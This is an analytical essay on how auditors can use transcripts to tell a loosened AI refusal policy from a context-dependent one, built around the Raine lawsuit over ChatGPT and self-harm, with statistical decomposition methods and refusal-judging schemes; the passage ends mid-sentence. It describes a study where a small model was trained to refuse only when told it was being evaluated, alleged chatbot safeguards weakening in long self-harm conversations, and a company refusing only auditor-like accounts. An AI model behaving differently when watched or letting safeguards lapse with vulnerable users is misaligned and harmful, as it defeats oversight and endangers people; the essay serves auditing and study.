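# Telling a loosened safety boundary from a context-sensitive one using transcripts alone

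## What an outside auditor sees and what the question is

AI chat systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse some requests. What they refuse depends on how the company trained the model, on the instructions and filters around it, and often on who is asking and what has already been said in the conversation. When a system starts to answer something it used to refuse, the company may have relaxed its policy, or the same policy may be giving a different result because the user, wording or setting has changed. Outsiders who want to know which of these happened usually have only transcripts, which record what people sent and what the system returned. They usually don't have the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the company's internal records.

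### Rules and use that moved together

A lawsuit over the death of a California teenager depends partly on this question. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. On 22 October their lawyers, Edelson PC, widened the case in the *First Amended Complaint*. Its claims are allegations, but the guidelines it quotes are documents OpenAI published.

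The family alleges that OpenAI weakened its written guidelines on self-harm twice. The 2022 version listed self-harm as inappropriate content, and the model was to refuse requests for such content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that version with the Model Spec. On mental-health topics, the assistant was now to give users space to feel heard, point them to support and crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation". The revision of 12 February 2025 left self-harm out of the section on disallowed content and placed it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

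The dates of these changes are clearer than their size. The lawyers read the 2022 text as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote covers "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower. A user who writes about feeling hopeless is not clearly asking for such content, and only the system's behaviour before May 2024 could show how it treated that user. The lawyers write that OpenAI took self-harm off the disallowed list in February 2025. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, describes the list as new and notes that OpenAI kept a separate instruction not to encourage or enable self-harm. The lawyers acknowledge that instruction and call it ineffective.

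Over the same months, Adam went from a few dozen ChatGPT chats a day in January 2025 to 200 in March and 300 in April, according to the lawyers' summary of the case, *News Alert* (2025). The share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 11% and then 17%. This is the "tenfold" rise that the family alleges, but the number of such chats grew far more, from fewer than one a day to about 50. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software also flagged more messages, from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week in April. Both counts rose, but they differ too much to be measuring the same thing.

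These figures describe what the conversations were about, not how often ChatGPT refused. The family bases its claim that the policy changed on the guidelines. If ChatGPT gave more dangerous answers in April than in January, the February revision could be the reason, but the policy could also have stayed the same while ChatGPT received more such requests in longer conversations. The family argues that the two are connected because the new rules drew Adam in and so changed how he used ChatGPT.

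Each side has put forward one of the two explanations. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a blog post saying that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The complaint cites test results that OpenAI published that same month, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions with single prompts and 73.5% in conversations of several turns. A gap like that can occur within one model without any change of policy over time, though part of it may come from harder questions if the testers didn't use the same requests in both formats. The family's lawyers call the long-conversation account a distraction from the removal of the refusal rule. They add that in Adam's logs ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange.

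That last observation is the right kind of evidence because it holds the length of the conversation fixed, but it is incomplete. ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default and which Adam left on, carried personal details from one conversation into the next, so ChatGPT had different information about him at a first exchange in April than at one in January. To show a loosening, the lawyers would also need a comparable first exchange, from before the change, in which ChatGPT refused.

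OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied that ChatGPT caused the death, said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and pointed to suicidal thoughts he had described as going back years before he used it. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI also cited unauthorised use and limits on its liability. The number of times ChatGPT directed Adam to help does not show how often it refused, because one message can both point a person to help and answer the question.

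In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine case to eleven others, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a coordination judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law.

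### The terms

The *deployed system* is everything that shapes an answer: the model, the system prompt (standing instructions the company places before the conversation), the filters on inputs and outputs, and any routing that sends some requests to a different model. For Adam Raine, it included GPT-4o, the memory feature and, according to his family, software that scored each message for risk. A user who gets a refusal generally cannot tell which part produced it.

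The *refusal policy* is a function r(q, c, t) giving the probability that the deployed system refuses request q in context c at date t. It is a probability because chat systems choose their words partly at random. If someone sends the same request 100 times under the same conditions and receives 70 refusals, r is near 0.7.

Policy here means the model's behaviour, not the company's written guidelines. A company can rewrite its guidelines without changing r if nobody retrains the model or edits its instructions to match. It can also shift r a long way by replacing the model, even if the guidelines stay the same. In May 2024 OpenAI changed both within five days, and a transcript from later that month could not show which change had affected r, though this doesn't matter when the question is only whether r moved.

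*Context* is anything besides the request that can change the answer, such as the role a user claims, the earlier turns of the conversation, the account, the country or the interface. It includes what the memory feature has stored about the user, but the feature itself is part of the deployed system.

*Loosening* is a fall over time in the probability of refusing the same request in the same context. For an earlier date t₁ and a later date t₂:

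r(q, c, t₂) < r(q, c, t₁)

*Context-dependent refusal* is a policy that refuses a request in some contexts and answers it in others, and does not change over time. For two contexts c₁ and c₂, r(q, c₁, t) is high, r(q, c₂, t) is low, and neither changes with t.

Suppose a system refuses a certain question 90% of the time in an opening message and 60% of the time after a hundred turns. If both rates are the same in January and April, the policy depends on context but hasn't loosened, even though a user whose conversations grow longer will see fewer refusals. If the rate for opening messages drops to 60% by April, the policy has loosened. Real systems can do both, with refusal rates that differ between contexts and also fall over time in one of them. The policy has then loosened in that context, so a careful auditor reports the request and context involved instead of judging the whole system.

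### Why the date cannot be a context

The distinction between a loosened boundary and a context-sensitive one depends on leaving the date out of the definition of context. If the date counted, an auditor could combine each context and date into a richer context, c* = (c, t), and rewrite the policy as R(q, c*), which can never change because the date is already one of its inputs. A system that refused a request until 11 February 2025 and answered it from the 12th onward would then have had one permanent policy of refusing in the "before the 12th" context and answering in the "from the 12th" context. Every possible history of refusals can be described this way, so loosening would be impossible by definition, and no transcript could count as evidence for or against it.

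A model's version number can also amount to a date. If the company moves everyone to a new version overnight, the version number only shows whether a request came before or after the switch. A workable test for context is whether two people who send the same request at the same moment could differ in it. They can differ in country, account or conversation history. They usually cannot differ in the version of the model behind the same service, so the version is part of the deployed system. In a staged release, however, a company may give the new version to a tenth of its accounts first. During those weeks the account is a context, and the policy loosens account by account. A date that a user types into a message is also a context, because anyone can type any date.

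Because the date is not allowed to count as context, a change that a company announced in advance still counts as a loosening, however steady the company's intentions were. In a post of 14 October 2025, which the Raine complaint reproduces, Altman wrote that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions "in most cases", and that in December, with fuller age checks, it would allow more, including erotica for verified adults. If an ordinary account was refused in November and answered in December, r would have fallen, whether or not the change was announced. Verified adults are a harder case, because if that status did not exist at the earlier date, r has no earlier value in that context. The auditor then has to choose an older context for comparison and defend that choice.

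### What the auditor can get hold of

Someone who can only read logs that other people produced is in the weakest position. The Raines began this way, with the conversations they found on their son's devices. The reader has no control over the requests, which the user chose, or the contexts, which came from the user's life. The comparison that would settle the matter may never have occurred. Old logs are still hard to replace because they record how the system behaved on past dates.

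An auditor with *black-box access*, who can send inputs and read outputs but nothing more, is better placed because they can choose the questions. They can send one request in two contexts on the same day, or repeat it a month later with the context unchanged, to test the terms in the definitions above directly. But they can question only the system now in service. Nobody can now question the ChatGPT of January 2025, with that month's filters, instructions and memory around the model, so an auditor who was not asking at the time must rely on whatever logs survive.

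Some programming interfaces also return the probability the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, and sometimes the probabilities of a few alternatives. These numbers can show that a model has become slightly more likely to begin with an apology well before the change appears in a count of refusals. However, they describe the model's calculation, and ordinary chat windows don't show them.

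An auditor is in the strongest position with access to the model's weights, the system prompts, the filter settings and a dated log of who changed what. With these records, the auditor could look up a change that everyone else has to infer. Litigants can get some of this material through discovery, the court-supervised exchange of evidence. The plaintiffs who asked San Francisco Superior Court to coordinate the ChatGPT cases expected discovery to cover terabytes of stored data.

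Only the first two positions count as working from transcripts alone. Token probabilities fall just outside, while weights, records and published guidelines like the Model Spec fall well outside. An auditor should still read the guidelines, which are public, but they are evidence of what a company wanted its system to do, and r has to come from what the system did.

### Whether the policy moved, and whether that was bad

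"Loosening" here means only that r fell. Whether the drop is bad depends on the request. If a system becomes more willing to give instructions for self-harm, its safeguards have failed, but if it stops refusing a sociology student who asks about Durkheim's study of suicide, someone has probably fixed a fault. Both changes may appear in transcripts as the same drop in r.

Altman's post makes both factual claims and a value judgment. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this made it less useful to many users who had no such problems. The Raines' lawyers deny that it was ever restrictive. Measurements of r from the right dates could in principle settle that factual disagreement, but transcripts can't determine how much usefulness to give up for a given amount of caution.

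The two questions are easiest to confuse in conversations with people in distress. Such a user would get a flat refusal under the family's reading of the 2022 guidelines, but a sympathetic hearing and a crisis line number under the 2024 text. In a September 2025 open letter cited in the complaint, a group of clinicians asked instead for an immediate message that the system is not human and cannot give the support needed, with directions to a trusted person or a crisis line. People can reasonably disagree about which reply serves the user best. A finding that flat refusals became rarer after May 2024 shows that behaviour changed, but not which reply is best. It is therefore safer to sort requests into harmful, harmless and disputed before reading the system's replies, because the replies tend to influence the sorting.

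## Why one fall in refusals has two explanations

Refusal counts usually combine requests from many people. Suppose a system refused a request 62% of the time in January and 38% in April. The fall could mean that the policy loosened, or that the same policy was applied to different people.

Hold the request q fixed, so that everyone asks the same thing. Let w(c, t) be the share of those requests that comes from context c at date t. Together these shares make up the *context mix*. The overall refusal rate is the sum, over all contexts, of each context's share times its refusal rate:

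R(t) = Σ w(c, t) × r(q, c, t)

Suppose a system receives requests in two contexts, from users who say they are health professionals and from anonymous users. In January, professionals send 30% of the requests, and the system refuses 20% of those. Anonymous users send the other 70%, and the system refuses 80% of those. The overall refusal rate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 80% = 62%.

By April many more professionals have found the service, raising their share from 30% to 70%. The system's refusals depend on context, and it treats each group exactly as before, so its boundary has not loosened. The overall refusal rate still falls to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38% because the mix has changed.

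Suppose instead that the mix stays at 30/70 and the company relaxes its policy in both contexts, so that the system refuses professionals 10% of the time and anonymous users 50%. The overall refusal rate is also 38% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50%).

A real log mixes requests as well as contexts, and the share of each request enters the sum in the same way as the share of each context. In Adam Raine's chats, for example, the mix of requests changed as the share of self-harm messages grew.

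### Splitting the change into two parts

An auditor who knows the mix and the rates at both dates can separate the two causes. The method comes from demography. A town full of pensioners has a higher death rate than a university town even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both, and in 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a gap into a part due to composition and a part due to the rates themselves. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula, which in the notation used here is:

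R(t₂) − R(t₁) = Σ (change in share × average of the two refusal rates) + Σ (average of the two shares × change in refusal rate)

The first sum is the mix part and the second is the policy part. When only the mix changes, the professionals' share rises by 0.4 and the anonymous share falls by 0.4. The mix part is then 0.4 × 20 − 0.4 × 80 = −24 points, and the policy part is zero. When only the rates change, the policy part is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × (−30) = −24 points, and the mix part is zero.

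The division is less clear-cut when the mix and the refusal rates both change. If the mix goes to 70/30 and the rates fall to 10% and 50%, the overall rate drops 40 points, from 62% to 22%. With Kitagawa's averages, each part accounts for 20 points. But the change of mix or the change of policy alone would have lowered the rate by 24 points. Those add up to 48, 8 too many, because the largest cut in refusals went to anonymous users and there were fewer of them to benefit by April. Kitagawa also had a three-part version that reports this overlap separately. An auditor who must give one figure for the policy part could defend 16, 20 or 24 points, depending on whether they use April's mix, the average or January's, and should say which they used.

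Economists know the method better by the names of Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who separately published regression-based versions in 1973 for studying wage gaps. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that this approach gives the same answer as Kitagawa's if the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are categories and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Refusals sorted by context meet the first two conditions, so an auditor can use whichever version is easier. Kitagawa's needs only rates and shares, so a company could publish enough for an outsider to do the calculation without releasing any conversations.

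The policy part is an average across groups, so it can be zero even when the policy has changed a lot. Suppose the mix stays at 30% professionals and 70% anonymous users, while the refusal rate falls from 20% to 6% for professionals and rises from 80% to 86% for anonymous users. The two changes cancel in the average, so the loosening for professionals and the tightening for anonymous users are visible only in the separate rates.

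A worse problem is that the policy part includes the effect of every context the auditor failed to record. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the method to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes that the component left unexplained by recorded characteristics includes the contribution of unobserved factors. In the case where the refusal rates fell to 10% and 50%, the auditor might have recorded who was asking but not how long the conversation had run. Perhaps the system always refused anonymous users 90% of the time in an opening message and 40% of the time later on. If opening messages went from 80% of their requests to 20%, their refusal rate would fall from 80% to 50% with no change of policy. For professionals, if those rates were 30% and 5% and opening messages went from 60% of requests to 20%, the refusal rate would fall from 20% to 10%. The whole 24-point policy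 part would then be a mix part. OpenAI's statement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations is an explanation of this type.

The split is also only arithmetic, so it does not identify the cause of each part. If a looser policy attracts people whom the system seldom refuses, the policy also caused the mix part of the fall, though the formula counts that part separately.

### Refusals can rise while the policy loosens

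A shift in the mix of users can also outweigh a policy change that moves the refusal rate in the opposite direction. In this example, professionals initially send 70% of requests, and the overall refusal rate is 38%. The company then loosens its policy for everyone, and the refusal rate falls from 20% to 10% for professionals and from 80% to 70% for anonymous users. Meanwhile, the service becomes popular with the general public, and professionals' share of requests falls to 30%. The new overall rate is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 70 = 52%. It has risen by 14 points even though the system refuses both groups less often. Kitagawa's formula gives a policy part of −10 points and a mix part of +24.

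Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. When the two groups' refusal rates differ by 60 points, each 1% of traffic that moves from professionals to anonymous users adds 0.6 points to the overall rate, so a move of about 17% would completely hide a ten-point loosening. A shift that large could easily happen when a company relaxes its rules and then gains many new users from the general public.

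According to Keiding and Clayton, two biostatisticians, a long-standing disagreement over how to compare rates comes from the difference between a ratio of averages and an average of ratios. The ratio of the overall rates here is 52/38, or about 1.37, so the system looks stricter. The ratios within the two contexts are 0.5 and 0.875, and any average of those is below 1. The results conflict because the two overall rates use different mixes of contexts. If the auditor applies the same mix to both dates, say 50/50, the overall rate falls from 50% to 40%. With any fixed mix, the overall rate must fall whenever the rate falls in every context. This method, which demographers call standardisation, requires the rate in each context, so an auditor who has only the totals cannot use it.

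### Why more transcripts do not help

Now remove the context labels, so that the auditor sees only whether the system refused each request. At least three accounts of what happened fit the same figures:

| | Professionals' share | Refusal rate for professionals | Refusal rate for anonymous users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 20% | 80% | 62% |
| April, same policy | 70% | 20% | 80% | 38% |
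| April, looser policy | 30% | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| April, stricter policy | 90% | 32% | 92% | 38% |

The last row may be the most troubling for an auditor. The system has become 12 points stricter with everyone, yet the overall refusal rate has fallen by 24 points because nearly all the requests now come from professionals. Without the context, the auditor can't tell whether the policy became stricter or looser.

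Under all three April accounts, each unlabelled transcript has a 38% chance of being a refusal, so any particular sequence of refusals and answers, however long, has the same probability under each. Statistical tests compare these probabilities, and because the ratio between any two is always exactly 1, the accounts are called *observationally equivalent*. Someone who began by thinking a loosening twice as likely as a change of mix should still think so after reading a million transcripts. Those transcripts would fix the April rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but the rate is the same under all three accounts.

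Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes the general distinction between statistical imprecision and identification problems, which the economist Tjalling Koopmans formalised in 1949. Statistical imprecision comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. An identification problem remains even with an infinite sample, and only better data or further assumptions can reduce it. Auditors who report a narrow margin of error around a fall in refusals have dealt with statistical imprecision but may not have addressed the identification problem.

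The equivalence of the two explanations depends on what the transcripts leave out. If users state their profession in the conversation, the auditor can sort the transcripts by context. Account numbers also help distinguish the explanations, even when nobody knows who holds the accounts. Suppose each account sends the request twice in April without its context changing, and each reply is drawn independently. The system would refuse both times in 22% of accounts if the policy stayed the same and the mix changed, and in 17.8% if the mix stayed the same and the refusal rates fell to 10% and 50%. Several hundred accounts would usually be enough to tell those figures apart.

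Even so, the auditor has ruled out only that particular loosening. The company might instead have relaxed its policy for four in every seven anonymous accounts, as in a staged release, cutting their refusal rate from 80% to 20%. Then 70% of all accounts would face a 20% refusal rate and 30% would face an 80% rate, exactly as if the newly relaxed accounts had belonged to professionals. No number of repeats can distinguish these two histories. Following the same accounts from January to April can't either, because an account whose user began to identify as a professional would show the same drop.

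### A theorem about tests, and how far it applies

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (February 2026) makes a formal argument of the same kind about a broader question: whether good behaviour in tests can establish that a model is aligned, in the sense of keeping to its intended rules in all situations. It starts from a set of hypotheses about the model. Each one implies a policy, which gives a probability for every action depending on the conversation so far and on a signal z. The signal is anything the model can observe that goes along with being under test, such as the wording of a system prompt. The theorem has three assumptions:

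- The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of conversations, which leaves out some possible ones.
- The hypotheses include policies that respond to z.
- Two different hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout the tested set and different behaviour somewhere outside it.

It follows that no test confined to that set can determine which of the two hypotheses is true. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities that the evaluator's procedure produces each input and that the model gives each reply. The input probabilities don't depend on the hypothesis, and the reply probabilities are, by assumption, the same under both. Each possible record therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no rule for reading the record can do better than a guess.

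The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, because an evaluator can't separate two hypotheses that agree on everything the evaluator can see. The important question is whether real models allow such pairs, and the paper addresses it by constructing an example. It reports fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to print a label for "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and a label for "comply" when it announced ordinary deployment. It chose the intended label every time on requests it had not seen in training.

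The switch depended heavily on the exact wording of the announcement. In 2,880 trials with reworded announcements, the model gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time. Two-thirds of its replies contained no valid label, and all but one of the 960 that did gave the refusal label. The experiment shows that a small training run can produce a policy that depends on a test signal. It is much weaker evidence about commercial systems, because the switch was deliberately trained, the signal was explicit, and the model printed labels instead of refusing or answering requests.

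The theorem fits pooled refusal counts if each hypothesis is a complete history of both the policy and the mix. The "same policy" and "looser policy" histories both match the unlabelled log but differ in the April rates for each group, which the log does not record. In the theorem, the evaluator has not tried enough situations, whereas the pooled log may contain every situation but lacks labels. An auditor with every conversation still could not tell the two histories apart if the context was not recorded, while a modest sample that included it might be enough. The refusal problem requires only that the system treat some users differently from others, not that it can detect a test.

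The theorem is also broader than the auditor's question, because it concerns behaviour in all situations, which no finite test can cover. Loosening, as defined earlier, concerns one request in one context at two dates, so an auditor can measure it directly by measuring the refusal rate there at both dates. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the auditor wants to generalise from test accounts to everyone else. A company could loosen its policy for ordinary users but keep refusing any account that resembled an auditor's, and the auditor's records would look the same as if nothing had changed.

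The paper also gives a limit on how large such a gap can be. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome between testing and ordinary use, and I is the amount of information the model's observations give about which setting it is in, then V ≤ √(2I). A system that receives no clue must therefore refuse at the same rate in both settings. Telling them apart with certainty takes about 0.69 nats (a unit of information based on natural logarithms), but a clue worth only 0.02 nats, about 3% of that, permits a 20-point difference in refusal rates. At 0.5 nats, the formula allows any difference.

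### What a limit on the mix is worth

An auditor who can't find the exact size of the policy part may still be able to narrow it to a range. Manski calls a quantity *partially identified* when the data and the assumptions rule out some of its logically possible values but leave more than one. His basic example is missing data. If 5% of the answers to a yes-or-no survey are missing, and nobody knows anything about them, they could all be yes or all be no. The true share of yes answers then lies in a range five percentage points wide, however many people took part.

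The same reasoning works for the context mix. Suppose the auditor has no context labels but has good grounds to think that at most 10% of traffic changed context between January and April. Changing a request's context can change its chance of refusal by at most 100 points, so the shift in traffic can change the overall rate by at most 10 points. The policy must then account for at least 14 of the 24 points. If the auditor also knows January's rates of 20% and 80%, the limit for each request drops from 100 points to 60. The mix can then account for at most 6 points, and the policy must account for at least 18.

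In general, let m be the share of traffic that changed context, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. Then:

size of the mix part ≤ m × (highest refusal rate − lowest refusal rate)

The figure of 6 points values the change of mix at January's rates. With Kitagawa's averages it could be as high as about 6.2.

| What the auditor knows about the mix | Most that the mix can explain | Least that the policy must explain |
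|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 24 points, or more | Nothing, and it may have tightened |
| At most 10% of traffic changed context | 10 points | 14 points |
| The same limit, plus January's rates | 6 points | 18 points |
| No traffic changed context | Nothing | 24 points |

This way of reporting follows a recommendation in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), a review of the field, to show how much each added assumption shrinks the range. The review also contains a close parallel to the first row. When researchers estimate the average effect of a treatment without assuming anything about who received it, the range always includes zero, so the data alone can't show whether the treatment helped or harmed. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A critic who rejects the 10% limit can use the first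 row instead, and the auditor then has to defend the limit rather than the arithmetic.

A policy part of at least 14 points shows that the boundary loosened in at least one context, because the policy part is a weighted average of the changes in each context, and at least one of them must have fallen by 14 points or more. With January's rates, the auditor can tell which one. Those rates and the overall 62% imply that professionals sent 30% of January's requests, so under the 10% limit they sent between 20% and 40% of April's. The April refusal rate for anonymous users would be highest if professionals sent 40% of requests and the system refused none of them, which would make it 38/0.6, or about 63%. The rate for anonymous users must therefore have fallen by at least 16 points from 80%. The auditor learns nothing about the April rate for professionals, since any value from 0% to 100% would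 fit.

In 1953, the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis used numerical examples of this kind to show what can be inferred from totals about the groups within them. A general treatment came only with Horowitz and Manski (1995), who worked out in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* what a researcher can still learn when some of the data is wrong. According to Molinari, Philip Cross and Manski later used those results to find the possible rates within each group when the outcome data doesn't record which group each case belongs to.

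Unusable transcripts widen the range again. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification (2026)* gives the Horowitz–Manski formula for yes-or-no outcomes in two groups, which here can be the two dates. Suppose 5% of January's transcripts and 10% of April's break off before the reply, and the rest show refusal rates of 62% and 38%. The true fall then lies between 14.7 and 29.7 points, and the width of that range is the sum of the two missing shares. If up to 10 points of the fall could come from the mix, the policy part could be as small as 4.7 points, which is still a loosening.

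How useful this is depends on where the limit on the mix comes from. The obvious source is the company's own figures for each type of account, though the company has an interest in the answer. A survey of users at both dates would be more independent but less exact. A short gap between the dates also helps, because few people change country or profession in a week, but a single business customer connecting through the API can change the mix overnight. Official counts of licensed professionals are less useful than they appear, because the context is what users say about themselves, and people without a licence can claim to have one.

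Combining two imperfect sources can give a narrower range than either gives alone. If account records put the professionals' share of April's requests between 20% and 45%, and a survey puts it between 35% and 60%, then the share is between 35% and 45% if both are right. Manski makes the same point with survival rates for the patients of three clinicians, where the two wider ranges determine the result and the narrowest adds nothing.

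Comparisons between places could supply the January rates. Suppose professionals send 30% of requests in one country and 50% in another, and the overall refusal rates are 62% and 50%. Extending a straight line through those two points gives refusal rates of 80% for anonymous users and 20% for professionals, which are correct if the system treats each group the same way in both countries. But if it refused 10% of professionals and 90% of anonymous users in the second country, the overall rate there would still be 50%, and the line would be the same. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data (2025)* warns against blindly applying methods that recover group rates from totals, and urges researchers to routinely check how sensitive their results are to the assumptions. A more cautious approach keeps the Duncan–Davis ranges and narrows them with assumptions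 about how a group's rate varies from place to place. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference (2026)* lists several studies that do this.

An auditor who can't defend any particular limit can instead calculate how much traffic would have to change context for the mix to explain the whole fall. With January's rates, the figure is 40%. Without them, it is at least 24%, and 24% is enough only if the system always refuses in one context and always answers in the other. Readers can then judge whether such a shift is plausible.

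Any limit applies only to the contexts counted in its source. Figures on account types don't measure the length of conversations, and a service could keep the same customers while all of them start having longer conversations. Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT grew so fast that nobody could credibly claim that only 10% of it had changed context. An auditor who sends the requests can keep the mix the same at both dates for every context they control.

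## Deciding what counts as a refusal

With the mix of contexts fixed, the auditor still needs a *judge* to mark each reply as a refusal or an answer. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another AI model. If it makes different mistakes in January and April, the measured refusal rate will change even when the policy and the mix have stayed the same.

### Turning replies into data

The simplest way to identify refusals is to search for set phrases. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, counts a reply as a refusal if its first 20 characters contain one of twelve strings, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". This method can count an expression of sympathy as a refusal. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a medical question that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and goes on to give advice. The method also misses refusals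 that use different wording. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a refusal by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that starts "I'm not going to help with this", which matches none of the twelve strings. The UniSAFE team checked by hand that its list caught every refusal by the models it tested, but a newer model may word its refusals differently.

Trained classifiers and general-purpose models can read the whole reply, and they usually do better than phrase matching. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two automatic judges with the labels on which three human raters agreed. WildGuard, a moderation model, matched 96.3% of those labels, and phrase matching matched 90.0%. The raters agreed with each other on 89.7% to 95.3% of replies, so WildGuard was about as consistent as a human rater.

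These figures depend heavily on the definition of a refusal. Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, counted any reply that didn't give the user what they asked for, including statements that a passage didn't contain the answer. Six published methods, tested against human labels, found between 0.4% and 94.1% of such replies. WildGuard was again the best, while a widely used list of phrases found 4.1%. That list was built to score attacks on safety training, so its low score here is weak evidence of how well it detects safety refusals.

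A model judge may refuse to evaluate a harmful exchange, and Li and colleagues lost 0.5% of their replies this way. It may also mistake a cautious answer for a refusal. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 replies that a small model had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27.2% of them.

Some refusals never appear as text. When a filter interrupts a reply from Claude, the API returns a stop code with the value "refusal" and adds no message, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. In a log that kept only the text, the reply would break off after a few words. Google used to report a block in a field inside the response. Google's *Safety settings* explains that in the newer interface, a blocked request fails with an error and a reason code, and the blocked content isn't returned. If an auditor's script discarded errors as network faults,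 it would miss all these refusals, and the system would seem to loosen on the day the script moved to the new interface.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour. For the auditor, the filters are part of the deployed system, so a block counts as a refusal, though recording blocks in a separate column can help show whether the filters or the model changed. Developers can set the filter thresholds themselves, so two apps using the same model on the same day may refuse different things. The threshold is therefore part of the context.

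### Replies between yes and no

Many replies neither refuse outright nor do what the user asked. Li and colleagues sort them with a scheme based on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in social situations. Its first stage looks only at what the reply did:

- *Full compliance* delivers what the user requested.
- *Partial compliance* delivers a recognisable part of it.
- *Non-compliance* doesn't deliver it, however useful the reply may be in other ways.

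Coders ignore whether a reply sounds like a refusal, because it can begin by declining and then give the requested help anyway. For non-compliant replies, they record the reason given (none, inability, the company's rules, or ethics) and features of the wording, such as an apology. One of these features is an *executed alternative*, where the system supplies something useful in place of what the user wanted, such as steps for securing your own account after a refusal to help break into someone else's.

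The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. The models complied fully 17% of the time, partially 4%, and not at all 77%. Filters blocked the remaining 2%, which the researchers left uncoded. About 39% of the non-compliant replies contained an executed alternative, so a judge that treats any long, helpful reply as an answer would miss many refusals. The judge model matched the human labels in 95 of 100 cases for the first stage, but in only 83% for executed alternatives.

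Whether partial refusals count as refusals can change the result of a comparison. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares two safety-training methods on harmless requests that look dangerous. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 39.9% full refusals and 1.0% partial refusals, while the new method produced 30.1% and 9.7%. The new method refuses about ten percentage points less often if only full refusals count, but only about one point less often if partial refusals count too. Researchers have no common rule for counting partial refusals. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses two standard tests, one that counts safe partial answers as compliance and another that counts partial refusals as refusals.

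### Safe completions

OpenAI's newer training method, which it used for GPT-5, produces more of these intermediate replies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made refusal context-dependent, with wording as the context in one example. The earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

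GPT-5 instead learned to choose between a direct answer, a *safe completion* that gives general guidance without usable detail, and a refusal that redirects the user. Further training penalised unsafe content according to its severity and rewarded helpfulness within those limits. GPT-5 was stricter than o3 on the innocent wording of the same fireworks question, declining to give the figures and offering safety standards and a checklist for suppliers.

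On other requests it was looser by design. OpenAI's older rule for illicit behaviour depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions, while the new one depends on whether the reply would give "meaningful facilitation" of harm. A question about how car thieves work can therefore now get a broad overview. Testing only the fireworks question would show a tightening, and testing only the car question would probably show a loosening, so test sets need separate requests for general information and for operational detail.

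OpenAI's own evaluation grades each reply as safe or unsafe and gives the safe ones a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. The scores don't convert neatly into refusals:

| Safe reply | Li and colleagues' label | OpenAI's helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | Non-compliance | 1 |
| A refusal with general safety advice | Non-compliance | 2 |
| A refusal with concrete alternatives that serve the user's goal | Non-compliance | 3 |
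| Part of what the user asked for | Partial compliance | 3 |
| Everything the user asked for | Full compliance | 4 |

Yuan and colleagues also compared two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in this part of their training. On malicious requests, safe completions raised the average helpfulness score by more than one point. Safety stayed about the same overall, though it fell slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. A judge that recognised only bare refusals would have reported a large loosening between the two versions, even though the share of unsafe replies barely changed.

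### How judge error changes the refusal rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of real answers that it labels as answers. If R is the true refusal rate, the judge will on average report:

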